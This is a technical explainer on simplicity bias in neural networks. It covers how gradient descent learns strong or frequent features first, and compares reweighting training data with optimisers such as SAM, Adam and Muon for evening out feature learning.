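# Changing the training data instead of the optimiser to reduce simplicity bias

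## What simplicity bias is and where one can act on it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set from examples during training. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn easy patterns first and keep relying on them, sometimes instead of harder patterns that predict just as well. Researchers have used it to explain why large networks succeed on new data, and also some of their stranger failures. One can reduce it by changing the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights based on errors on the examples, or by keeping the optimiser and changing the examples.

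### Many solutions with zero training error

Take a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. For an input x the network produces a number f(x), and the sign of that number is its answer. A loss function scores the answer against the true label y. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), is close to zero when f(x) is large and has the right sign, and it grows as f(x) moves to the wrong side. Gradient descent (GD) averages this loss over the training examples, computes the gradient of the average L with respect to the weights W, and takes a small step downhill:

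W ← W − η∇L(W)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the same kind of step but computes it from a small random batch of examples. A feature is a pattern in the input that helps predict the label, such as the shape of a beak or a patch of blue.

The aim of training is low error on new examples. Standard theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and uses training error to estimate test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical guarantee for this estimate holds only if the family of functions a network can express has limited capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Modern networks don't meet that condition. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gave random labels to the images of CIFAR-10,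 a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and left the settings of SGD unchanged. The networks still reached zero training loss. A network that has fitted random labels can only guess on new images, even though its training error is as low as that of a network that classifies them well.

With more weights than examples, many solutions can fit the data, and the training algorithm determines which one is reached. Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its only training example is x = (1, 2) with target 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit this example exactly but give different outputs for almost every other input. With a squared loss, every gradient points along (1, 2), so GD that starts from zero can move only along that line. It stops at (1, 2), giving the second input, which is twice as large as the first, twice the weight. This is the solution with the smallest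 norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount the general result for linear regression, which is that SGD converges to the smallest-norm fit when there are at least as many weights as examples.

### A bird classifier that reads the background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds cut from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The bird's body is a core feature, meaning that it predicts the label wherever anyone uses the model. The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label only as a result of how the researchers assembled the training data.

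A standard image network, ResNet50, classified all 4,795 training images correctly. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on test data like the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Some combinations were rare in training, with only 56 images showing a waterbird on land. The network fitted these too, but whatever it used to classify them did not generalise to new images.

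Waterbirds is good evidence that networks rely on backgrounds, but weaker evidence about why. A background differs from a bird in several ways at once, so the dataset does not isolate simplicity as the cause. Isolating it requires data in which the experimenter controls how simple each feature is.

### From learning first to relying exclusively

Early results concerned the order in which networks learn functions. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks learn low-frequency functions, which vary smoothly, faster than high-frequency ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) compared networks during training with linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs. It measured how much less information the network's output gives about the label once the linear classifier's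 output is known. On a two-way split of the CIFAR-10 classes, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance when the network first matched it. A random classifier equally informative about the label accounted for 31%. The network then improved in ways that no linear model could explain, but it kept the linear part, even when trained until it fitted every example.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) then proved a version of this in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. For a two-layer network and well-behaved inputs in d dimensions, the network's predictions stay close to those of a model that is linear in the inputs, or in the inputs and their length, for a number of steps proportional to d·log(d)/η. When the data is well-conditioned and only the first layer is trained, that is long enough for the linear model to get close to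 its optimum. The proof assumes only that the labels are bounded, so the early linear behaviour occurs even when the task is not linear.

Learning simple features first does harm when the network never goes on to learn the complex ones, and Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found such cases in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In their synthetic data, a single cut along one coordinate separates the two classes. Along each of the other coordinates, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four linear pieces to separate them. Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly on its own. To see which ones a trained network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values across examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were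 249 of them and only one simple one. The network was able to learn the complex coordinates, since it used them and reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent.

The same happened with images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard architectures used only the digit, though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues also limited the simple coordinate to at most 95% accuracy, while each complex coordinate still gave 100%. Small networks still used the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on test data from the training distribution. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

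These datasets exaggerate the separation between features by placing them in different coordinates or different halves of an image, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the harms extend to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute researchers' reliance on such datasets to the lack of a general definition of "feature", and give a rigorous account for networks with one hidden layer. Recent models provide more evidence that networks learn simple features first than that they rely on them exclusively. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review work on language models whose predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples, across model sizes and architectures. On exclusive reliance, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a result from the same year that transformers,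 the architecture behind current language models, have a simplicity bias strong enough that one can construct noisy datasets from which they fail to learn the right rule.

### Four meanings of "simple"

The experiments above define simplicity in several ways. For Nakkiran and Hu, simple means linear; Shah and colleagues extend this by counting linear pieces; and for Rahaman, it means low-frequency. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists further notions and says they are not equivalent. Biderman and colleagues make the same point about two of them: a preference for low frequencies concerns the function the network computes, whereas learning averages before correlations concerns the statistics of the data, and neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other.

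Simple can also mean short to describe. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the function p with the lowest total L(p) + N·D(p), where L(p) is the number of bits needed to write the function down, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example needed because of its wrong predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a background rule takes 100 bits to write down and 0.3 extra bits per image, while a bird-shape rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.05 extra bits per image. The background rule has the lower total up to 3,600 images, and the bird-shape rule has the lower total after that. More varied backgrounds would increase the background rule's extra bits per image, so the switch would happen with fewer images. On a semi-synthetic task with coloured digits, Marty and colleagues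 found that networks switched features along the predicted path. A weakness of this account is that L(p) depends on the language used to describe the function. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that which single function counts as simple always depends on the encoding.

The methods that change the data mostly avoid this dispute, because they treat a feature as simple if the model learns it early in training. Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization*, analyse data with a fast-learned and a slow-learned feature. Both are directions in the input, equally simple by Shah's count of linear pieces. The fast one is stronger, by enough that the model learns it sooner even though some examples lack it. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026),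 from the same research group, defines lower simplicity bias as more even learning times across features. It measures evenness by entropy, which is highest when every feature takes the same share of the time.

This definition is practical because one can observe what a network learns early from a dataset without first defining complexity. But it stretches the meaning of "simple". A feature may be learned late because it is intricate, faint or merely rare, and adding examples addresses rarity much more directly than intricacy. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that the underlying bias is towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, which happen to be simple either in nature or because of how the data was collected. If they are right, the composition of the data is close to the root cause of the bias.

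### Acting on the data or on the optimiser

One can act on simplicity bias by changing the training data, the optimiser, the loss or the architecture. In gradient descent, the gradient is an average of one term per example. Upsampling, or adding copies of chosen examples, changes this average because an example that appears k times counts k times. The 56 waterbirds on land supply about 1.2% of the terms in Waterbirds, and with k = 10 they would supply about 10.6%. Changing the optimiser alters the step taken on the same examples. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes its gradient at a nearby point of higher loss, and Muon rescales each update so that all its directions have about the same size. Sagawa and colleagues changed the loss, minimising that of the worst group. The architecture is another place to act, since *SimBa* (2024) traces part of the bias to components such as normalisation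 layers and residual connections.

The architectural part of simplicity bias limits what a different optimiser or dataset can achieve. Neither removes this part, though either may outweigh it. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a tendency towards simple functions that exists even before training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) recounts a 2018 test of how far that tendency reaches. The test estimated the probability of getting each function by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. These probabilities correlated well with the probabilities that SGD would find the same functions.

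### Two goals that are easy to confuse

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the original training data. Robustness is accuracy when the test data differ. It is often measured by worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst. In-distribution accuracy and robustness can change almost independently. Sagawa and colleagues trained models on Waterbirds with a strong penalty on large weights, and ordinary training gave 95.7% average accuracy and 21.3% worst-group accuracy. Training on the worst group's loss instead raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%, while average accuracy rose only to 96.6%.

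Simplicity bias can hurt robustness or in-distribution accuracy. Relying on the background is a failure of robustness, while Shah's networks lost accuracy on the training distribution, staying near 95% where 100% was possible. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes an intermediate case, in which some groups did worse on balanced data with no obvious shortcut, only because they were more complex for the model. Nguyen and colleagues aim to improve in-distribution accuracy and assume that every feature in the training data is relevant at test time. Under that assumption, the fast-learned feature is useful, but the network relies on it too much. A gain in this setting is little evidence that the method would help on data with a misleading background.

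### Why train on the wrong distribution?

Changing the training data seems likely to reduce in-distribution accuracy. If the test data follow the original distribution, the original training loss is the natural estimate of the test loss, and duplicating some examples biases that estimate. A model too small to fit everything would then lose accuracy on common examples and gain it on the duplicated ones.

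Nguyen and colleagues raise this objection and reply that many solutions have zero training error. A network that classifies every original example correctly also classifies every copy correctly, so duplicating examples does not change which solutions have zero error, but it may change which of them training reaches. This reply depends on the network being able to fit all its training data, and a language model that sees its text about once may not get there.

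In the linear regression above, duplicating examples changes the speed of GD but not the solution it reaches, because every gradient is still a combination of the same examples and GD from zero still ends at the smallest-norm fit. Any benefit must therefore come from stopping early or from something that linear regression lacks, such as features that change during training. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a mechanism of the second kind, in which a network that starts to learn some features only late tends to overfit the examples that contain them, and so does not learn those features in a form that works on new data. However, their theorems cover the early phase of training, and the evidence that learning features more evenly improves test accuracy is experimental.

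General theory does not settle whether simpler functions should generalise better or worse. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties good generalisation to the simplicity of an individual function in the way that classical results tie it to the capacity of a whole family of functions. Measurements on real image networks are mixed. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes which raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class.

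## Why gradient descent learns some features before others

Gradient descent learns a feature faster when the feature is strong and when many training examples contain it. This can be stated exactly for two small models, a nonlinear network that learns two features of different strength and a linear model that learns classes of different frequency.

### Two features and a patch of noise

Nguyen and colleagues work with inputs made of three patches, each a list of d numbers, like an image cut into three pieces. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One patch is the slow-learned feature, β_d·y·v_d, where v_d is a fixed direction of length one and β_d is the feature's strength. Another is the fast-learned feature, β_e·y·v_e, where β_e is greater than β_d and v_e is at right angles to v_d. Only a share α of the examples contain the fast-learned feature, and in the rest this patch is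 zero. The third patch is random noise, different in every example and unrelated to the label. The patches can come in any order.

Both features flip direction with the label, so either one is enough to classify any example that contains it. A network that used only the slow feature could classify every example, while one that used only the fast feature would have to guess on the fraction 1 − α of examples that lack it. With α = 0.9, the second network would be right about 95% of the time.

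The network is a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters w_1, …, w_J to every patch. It takes the inner product of each filter with each patch, cubes the results and adds them up:

f(x) = Σ_j Σ_p ⟨w_j, x^(p)⟩³

The inner product ⟨w_j, v⟩ is the alignment of filter w_j with a feature v. Nguyen and colleagues use the largest alignment across all filters to measure how well the network has learned v.

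### The gradient along each feature

For a patch β·y·v, the derivative of the cubed term with respect to the filter w is 3β³·y·⟨w, v⟩²·v. Two of the three factors of β come from the squared inner product and one from the patch itself. The logistic loss multiplies this by −y·ℓ_i, where ℓ_i = 1/(1 + exp(y_i·f(x_i))). This factor is ½ when the network's output on example i is zero, and it approaches zero as the network fits the example. The two factors of y cancel, so every example that contains a feature pushes the filter in the same direction. One step of GD with learning rate η on N examples therefore raises the two alignments by

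fast feature: η·(3β_e³/N)·⟨w, v_e⟩²·(sum of ℓ_i over the αN examples that contain it)

slow feature: η·(3β_d³/N)·⟨w, v_d⟩²·(sum of ℓ_i over all N examples)

At the start of training every ℓ_i is close to ½, so if a filter is equally aligned with both features, the fast feature's gradient is αβ_e³/β_d³ times the slow one's. This ratio exceeds one exactly when α^(1/3)·β_e > β_d, which is the condition in Nguyen and colleagues' theorem.

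With β_e = 1, β_d = 0.2 and α = 0.9, the factor is 0.9/0.008, or about 112. Doubling β_d to 0.4 reduces it to about 14. Frequency matters much less in this model. To reduce the factor to one at β_d = 0.2, the fast feature would have to appear in only 0.8% of examples. The cube comes from the choice of activation, and a fifth-power activation would give β⁵ instead. The sizes of these ratios therefore don't apply to practical networks, though the direction of the effect may.

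The squared alignment in the formula widens the gap further, because an alignment grows faster as it gets larger. While the ℓ_i stay near ½, an alignment a changes by c·a² per step, for some constant c. With small steps this gives a(t) = a₀/(1 − c·a₀·t), which stays near a₀ for a long time and then rises sharply as t approaches 1/(c·a₀). If both alignments start from the same a₀, then by the time the fast feature's alignment rises sharply, the slow feature's has grown by less than 1% at β_d = 0.2 and by about 8% at β_d = 0.4.

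The theorem proves this for a small enough learning rate. It gives a time roughly proportional to 1/(η·α·β_e³·σ₀), where σ₀ is the typical size of the initial weights. By then, with high probability, some filter's alignment with the fast feature has reached about 1/β_e, large enough to affect the output substantially, while no filter's alignment with the slow feature has grown beyond its initial order of σ₀.

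The proof assumes that every filter starts out positively aligned with both features. Random weights don't guarantee this, and a negative alignment only moves slowly towards zero. This probably matters little because the theorem concerns the best-aligned filter. With a factor of 112, the slow feature would need a starting alignment about 112 times larger to be learned first, but when the factor is near one, the random initial weights can decide the order.

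### Making the slow feature stronger

Nguyen and colleagues also trained this network on synthetic data, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples made of patches of 50 numbers. The network had 40 filters and was trained for 600 steps of GD without momentum, with β_e = 1 and α = 0.9. At β_d = 0.2, its alignment with the fast feature rose sharply around step 250, before its alignment with the slow feature. At β_d = 0.4, the network still learned the fast feature first, but test accuracy was clearly higher. Nguyen and colleagues say accuracy rose because the network could now classify examples that lack the fast feature.

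The order of learning agrees with the theorem. The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. The training and test examples came from the same distribution, so raising β_d also made the test easier by making the slow feature easier to detect. The experiment also changed a feature's strength within each example, whereas duplicating examples changes how many of them contain it.

### Class frequency in a linear model

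*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) gives the cleanest formula for the effect of frequency alone. In its data, class c makes up a share p_c of the examples. The average inputs of the classes all have length μ and are at right angles to one another. Each example is its class's average plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction. A linear model with one output per class is trained on this data by GD on a squared loss, starting from zero.

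Because the class directions do not interact, one can follow a single number w_c for each class, the weight from the class's direction to its output. Each step changes it by

w_c ← w_c + η·(μp_c − (μ²p_c + σ²)·w_c)

The term μp_c measures how strongly the direction goes together with the label. The term μ²p_c + σ² is the average squared size of the inputs along that direction. Every step removes the same proportion of the remaining distance to the final value, so for small η the weight follows the curve

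w_c(t) ≈ [μp_c/(μ²p_c + σ²)]·(1 − exp(−η(μ²p_c + σ²)t))

The rate in the exponent rises with the class's frequency. Vasudeva and colleagues plot an example with μ = 1, σ² = 0.125, η = 0.01 and class frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. According to the formula, the three weights reach 95% of their final values after about 480, 705 and 920 steps. The classes differ only in frequency, so the composition of the dataset alone determines the order in which they are learned.

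Noise can hide this order because σ² adds the same amount to every rate, so a large σ² makes the rates nearly equal. With σ² = 2 in the example above, they would be 2.5, 2.3 and 2.2 times η. The order returns if the model has two linear layers and starts from very small weights. The learning time is then roughly proportional to 1/(μp_c), without the noise term, so the class with frequency 0.2 takes about 2.5 times as long as the class with frequency 0.5.

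The formula assumes unlimited data, but the curves closely matched those from a run with 2,000 samples and random initial weights. To connect classes to features, Vasudeva and colleagues also examined coloured digits in which colour agreed with the label in 99% of training images. They found that the directions of largest variation corresponded to colour and that weaker directions corresponded to the shape of the digit. This independently supports the idea that the data helps to set the order of learning, since it comes from a different research group and a different model.

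### What the two models leave out

In the linear model, as in the linear regression described earlier, the order of learning doesn't affect where training ends, so learning a rare class late is a disadvantage only if training stops early. With unlimited data, there are also no individual examples to memorise. The patch model has individual examples and a nonlinear network, but its theorem covers training only until the network has learned the fast feature.

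Every feature in both models is a single direction, so neither model includes complexity in the everyday sense. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) varied both the frequency and the complexity of tasks, and frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. A network could learn a frequent task after a rarer one if the frequent task was more complex, so a feature learned late isn't necessarily rare. A measure of each feature's usefulness that accounted for both frequency and complexity still predicted the loss well.

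Learning in stages also happens outside the setting of patches and cubic activations. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives a general account of two-layer networks that learn features one after another, and predicts the order, timing and size of the resulting drops in loss. It proves that its approximation converges to the true training dynamics for one class of simplified linear networks as the initial weights approach zero.

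### Why late learning can turn into memorisation

In practical networks, the gap between early and late learning can last for much of training. Nguyen and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images into a fast-learned and a slow-learned cluster and trained a network for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. On average, the network first classified an image correctly at epoch 0.9 in the fast cluster and epoch 3.7 in the slow one. It then went back to misclassifying the average image about 4 times in the fast cluster and 15 times in the slow one, before classifying it correctly for the rest of training from epochs 46 and 106 respectively. The learning rate was cut tenfold at epoch 100, which may have allowed many of the slow images to stay correctly classified.

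Nguyen and colleagues assert, but do not prove, that learning a feature late can lead to overfitting. The gradient formulas suggest how this could happen. Once the network has fitted the examples that contain the fast feature, their ℓ_i are close to zero. The sum that drives learning of the slow feature then has only (1 − α)N sizeable terms left, a tenth of the original number when α = 0.9.

The network can also fit an example through its noise. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient along an example's own noise patch ξ_i. It has the same form as the gradient along a feature, except that the length of the noise replaces β and only one example contributes. In the synthetic experiment above, the noise patch has a typical length of about 0.88, compared with 0.2 for the slow feature. Cubed, these lengths are 0.69 and 0.008, so at equal alignment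 the noise of one example contributes as much to a filter's gradient as the slow feature does in 86 examples.

While all 10,000 examples are still unfitted, the slow feature's gradient is about 116 times that of any single example's noise. When only the 1,000 examples without the fast feature remain, the ratio falls to about 12. In a training set of 800 examples, only 80 would remain, and the noise's gradient would be larger than the feature's. This calculation ignores the considerable overlaps between the noise of different examples in 50 dimensions, but it shows why a delay can matter. When the network fits an example through its noise, that example's ℓ_i also falls, so the example stops contributing to the slow feature's gradient.

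The argument depends on every example containing the slow feature, including the examples that the network fits early. Nguyen, Li and colleagues use a variant in which each example contains only one of the two features. The fast feature's initial advantage is then about 1,125 instead of 112. But fitting the examples that contain the fast feature does not reduce the slow feature's gradient, because those examples never contributed to it. The slow feature therefore competes with noise under the same conditions early and late in training, and any harm must come from its rarity rather than from the delay.

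*Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (2022) describes a similar sequence with a single feature that is strong in some examples and weak in others. After GD has fitted the strong examples, their gradients become negligible, and GD memorises the weak ones. In the paper's experiments, momentum, which adds an average of past gradients to each step, prevented this memorisation because the past gradients still pointed along the shared feature. Practical training usually includes momentum, as did Nguyen and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, so an analysis of plain GD may overstate the problem. In the patch model, however, the past gradients point mostly along the fast feature, which the late-learned examples lack, so momentum should help less there.

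*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) shows the role of noise most clearly, by comparing two versions of a task with a spurious feature. When examples have no individual noise, the model learns the spurious feature first, but it then has to learn the core feature to fit the minority examples, and it generalises well. With individual noise, the model uses the noise to fit the minority examples and reaches zero training loss, which leaves no training signal for learning the core feature. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found signs of the same process inside trained networks. A small set of neurons was critical for accuracy on minority training examples but had little effect on the majority, and the networks did poorly on minority examples at test time. Both papers study data with spurious features, so they are stronger evidence that networks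 memorise atypical examples than that this memorisation lowers accuracy on ordinary test data.

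## How other optimisers even out learning, and when a data change matches them

Gradient descent moves the weights along each feature in proportion to the gradient along it, so it learns strong or frequent features faster. SAM, Adam and Muon change how far the weights move along each feature without changing the training examples. Changing the examples can reproduce part of this effect, and in simple models one can calculate how much.

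### SAM slows the fast feature most

SAM starts each step with an ordinary gradient but uses it to move uphill, to nearby weights with a higher loss. It then computes the gradient at those weights and applies it to the original ones:

W ← W − η∇L(W + ρ_t·∇L(W)), with ρ_t = ρ/‖∇L(W)‖

The constant ρ is the distance to the nearby point. Every step needs two gradients, so training takes about twice as long. SAM's inventors designed it to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Nguyen and colleagues add an explanation in terms of features.

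In their patch model, let a_e and a_d be a filter's alignments with the fast and the slow feature. Moving uphill makes the network worse at using both, so both alignments shrink. If one treats the factors ℓ_i as constant early in training, the alignments at the nearby point are

fast feature: a_e·(1 − 3ρ_t·α·β_e³·a_e)

slow feature: a_d·(1 − 3ρ_t·β_d³·a_d)

The gradient along a feature depends on the square of the alignment, so SAM's step along each feature is GD's step multiplied by the square of the bracketed factor. This factor is smaller for the fast feature, so SAM slows the learning of both features but slows the fast one more.

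For example, take a single filter with both alignments at 0.1, and let β_e = 1, β_d = 0.2, α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.02. The fast feature's gradient is about 112 times the slow one's, so nearly all of SAM's uphill move goes along the fast feature. This lowers the fast feature's alignment to 0.08, while the slow feature's stays just below 0.1. Each step scales with the square of the alignment, so SAM's step is 64% of GD's along the fast feature and more than 99% of GD's along the slow one. The ratio of the fast feature's step to the slow one's therefore drops from about 112 to about 72, which is still large. Nguyen and colleagues prove that SAM, like GD, learns the fast feature first.

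They also prove that SAM learns the two features more evenly. From the same starting weights, and with η and ρ small enough, the difference between the best fast alignment and the best slow alignment is smaller under SAM than under GD at every step of early training. The proof assumes that the fast alignment already leads by at least ρ. This result alone doesn't show that SAM differs from a slower version of GD, because lowering GD's learning rate would also shrink the difference at every step by putting GD at an earlier point on the same path. A further theorem therefore compares the gradients' directions, and shows that when both gradients are scaled to the same length, SAM's has a larger component along the slow feature.

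In the synthetic experiment described earlier, GD's alignment with the fast feature rose sharply around step 250 and SAM's around step 450. From about step 500, SAM's alignment with the slow feature was higher than GD's, although the proof shows that it is no higher than GD's early in training.

A rough estimate may explain why the order reversed. The slow feature loses about nine tenths of its training signal once the network has fitted the fast one. If this drop happened all at once when the fast alignment rose, by step 500 the slow feature would have received the equivalent of 275 full steps of training under GD and 455 under SAM. On this estimate, SAM helps the slow feature mostly by delaying this drop. GD with a lower learning rate would delay it too, but would also slow the learning of the slow feature in the same proportion.

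Nguyen, Li and colleagues prove that SAM also reduces the gradient along each example's noise, but the reduction is tiny in large datasets because the term subtracted in the bracket for noise is divided by the number of examples. With the values from the synthetic experiment and equal alignments, this term is about 13,000 times smaller than the fast feature's and 116 times smaller than the slow feature's. SAM therefore slows the learning of noise less than that of either feature, and this reduction alone is unlikely to prevent much memorisation.

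Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan perturbed only the last layer of a network and found that SAM led to more diverse features. The most popular explanation of SAM's accuracy still concerns the curvature of the loss, but the two explanations are compatible.

### Adam moves every weight by a similar amount

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for its squared gradient. After a correction for starting both averages at zero, the update is

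w ← w − η·m/√v

If the averages contain only the current gradient g, then m/√v = g/|g|, which is +1 or −1. Every weight then moves by η, however large or small its gradient. This is called sign descent, and Adam's first step has this form. Theorists often study sign descent in place of Adam because each step depends only on the current gradient.

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared sign descent with GD on points in a plane. The negative class forms one cluster to the left of the origin. The positive class forms two clusters to the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. A vertical line separates most of the points, but the best possible boundary bends around the negative cluster. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output weights are fixed at +1 or −1.

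Under GD with very small steps, every neuron ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, so the network ignores the vertical coordinate and its boundary is a straight line. Under sign descent, a neuron with a positive output weight moves by η in both coordinates at every step, so it ends up on a diagonal. A neuron with a negative output weight moves steadily left, while its vertical steps alternate in sign and cancel out.

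The boundary can be found by summing the neurons' outputs. At a point (x₁, x₂) with x₁ negative and x₂ larger than |x₁|, a quarter of the neurons contribute x₁ + x₂ and half contribute x₁, so the total is proportional to 3x₁ + x₂. By symmetry, the whole boundary is 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, which bends at the origin. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues prove that this boundary makes fewer errors than the vertical line on new data from the training distribution if the clusters are far enough apart relative to their width. In a simulation with 100 neurons and Adam's running averages switched on, the neurons settled in the same three directions.

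The theorems use unlimited data and a linear loss, whose gradient does not shrink as the network fits the examples. They therefore do not cover a major effect in the patch model, where fitted examples stop contributing to the gradient. The two informative directions also lie along the coordinate axes, which suits an optimiser that handles each weight separately.

How evenly sign descent learns two features can depend on whether they lie along the coordinate axes. Suppose the downhill direction has a component of 112 along a fast feature, (1, 1)/√2, and a component of 1 along a slow feature, (1, −1)/√2. Its coordinates are 113/√2 and 111/√2. Both are positive, so sign descent increases both weights by η, which moves them only along the fast feature. If the features lay along the axes, sign descent would move the weights equally far along both.

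### Muon gives every direction the same size

Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any gradient matrix G can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece connects one direction v_i in the layer's input to one direction u_i in its output. The sizes s_i are called singular values. GD keeps these sizes, so a piece with a large singular value changes the weights most. Muon applies the same decomposition to a running sum of gradients and sets every nonzero size to one:

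W ← W − η·(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

Muon approximates this sum with about five rounds of matrix multiplication. Spectral gradient descent, the version that theorists study, uses the exact sum and only the current gradient. Rotating the coordinates rotates the update with them, so Muon, unlike Adam, does not depend on the choice of axes.

Vasudeva and colleagues solved spectral descent for the linear model with classes of different frequency. With a small η, straight lines replace GD's exponential curves, and the weight for class c follows

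w_c(t) = η·t until it reaches μp_c/(μ²p_c + σ²), where it stays.

All the weights grow at the same rate, and each stops at the value gradient descent would eventually reach. A rare class has a lower final value, so it finishes first. If the model has L linear layers and very small initial weights, the stopping time is proportional to the L-th root of the final value, so the classes finish closer together as depth increases.

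Muon's steps don't shrink with the gradient, and that alone could explain a faster start. To test this, Vasudeva and colleagues added normalised GD, which takes steps of constant length in GD's direction. It followed the same path as GD, but faster. Spectral descent still had a lower loss on the rarest class early in training, and they prove that its lead over both kinds of GD grows at least linearly until spectral descent has fitted that class. The proof requires the rarest class to be much rarer than it is in their plotted example.

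The equal rates depend on each class having its own input direction and its own output. When two features affect the same filters, as in the patch model, the pieces of the gradient can mix them. Vasudeva and colleagues tested a nonlinear network by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with half of the classes 20 times as common as the rest. The singular values of the matrix of the network's outputs on all the training images stayed closer to equal under Muon than under normalised GD or sign descent, both with momentum. In a smaller experiment, they trained a two-layer linear model to match organisms to attributes. With GD, the model learned to separate plants from animals well before it learned finer categories, while with Muon it learned all levels at similar rates. The model classified everything correctly by step 120 with either optimiser, so the choice affected only the order of learning.

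### Rare facts and rare words

Language is a natural test for an optimiser that favours rare items, because a few words and facts make up much of any text and most others rarely appear. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a transformer that benefit most from Muon. They trained a language model with 160 million weights, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the others. After 10,000 steps, the loss on held-out text was 3.924 with Adam throughout and 3.565 with Muon throughout.

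Using Muon only for the matrices that determine which words attend to which gave 3.893, about 9% of the improvement. Using it only for the feed-forward layers and the matrices that carry information between words gave 3.586, about 94% of the improvement. Earlier research found that transformers store facts in these parts. Wang and colleagues describe such a store as an associative memory, a matrix W = Σ_k ẽ_k·e_kᵀ that turns a question vector e_k into an answer vector ẽ_k. Each fact is one term in this sum. In the gradient, the size of a term depends on the fact's frequency, and Muon removes that difference.

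They then trained the model on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, a few of whom appeared very often while most appeared rarely. With every optimiser, the model learned the frequently seen people almost perfectly. It learned the rare ones poorly with SGD, better with Adam, and fastest and most evenly with Muon.

A theorem about a single step shows the contrast in a simpler setting. It assumes K facts with orthogonal vectors, where some facts are common and others rare. Suppose the step is large enough for the best-learned fact to have probability 1 − ε. Under Muon, the worst-learned fact then has nearly the same probability, while under GD its probability goes to zero as K grows. Under sign descent, the result depends on the vectors' coordinates, as in the two-feature example above. Some choices of vectors give perfectly even learning, and others leave the worst-learned fact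 with a probability near zero.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, extended the analysis from one step to the whole of training. Without errors in the labels and with a learning rate of one, the loss on fact j after t steps is proportional to

1/(p_j·t) under GD, and about K·e^(−t) under Muon.

p_j is the frequency of fact j. A fact 100 times rarer than another takes about 100 times as many steps under GD to reach the same loss, whereas under Muon its frequency makes almost no difference. When some labels are random and the frequencies follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^(−β), Muon's loss approaches its minimum roughly as 1/T² after T steps. GD's loss can approach it no faster than about 1/T^(1−1/β), or 1/√T when β = 2. Li and colleagues also show that sign descent could match Muon if someone first rotated the weights so that each fact had its own coordinates,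 but nobody knows that rotation in advance.

These results, from several research groups, all show that Muon learns rare and frequent items more evenly than GD does. Its advantage over Adam is less consistent. Vasudeva and colleagues trained small transformers on 500 children's stories, and Muon learned both rare and frequent words faster than Adam. They also used a version of the MNIST digits with ten classes of 5,000 images and 10,240 classes of five images. GD with momentum made almost no progress on the small classes, but Adam and Muon both reduced the training loss on them towards zero.

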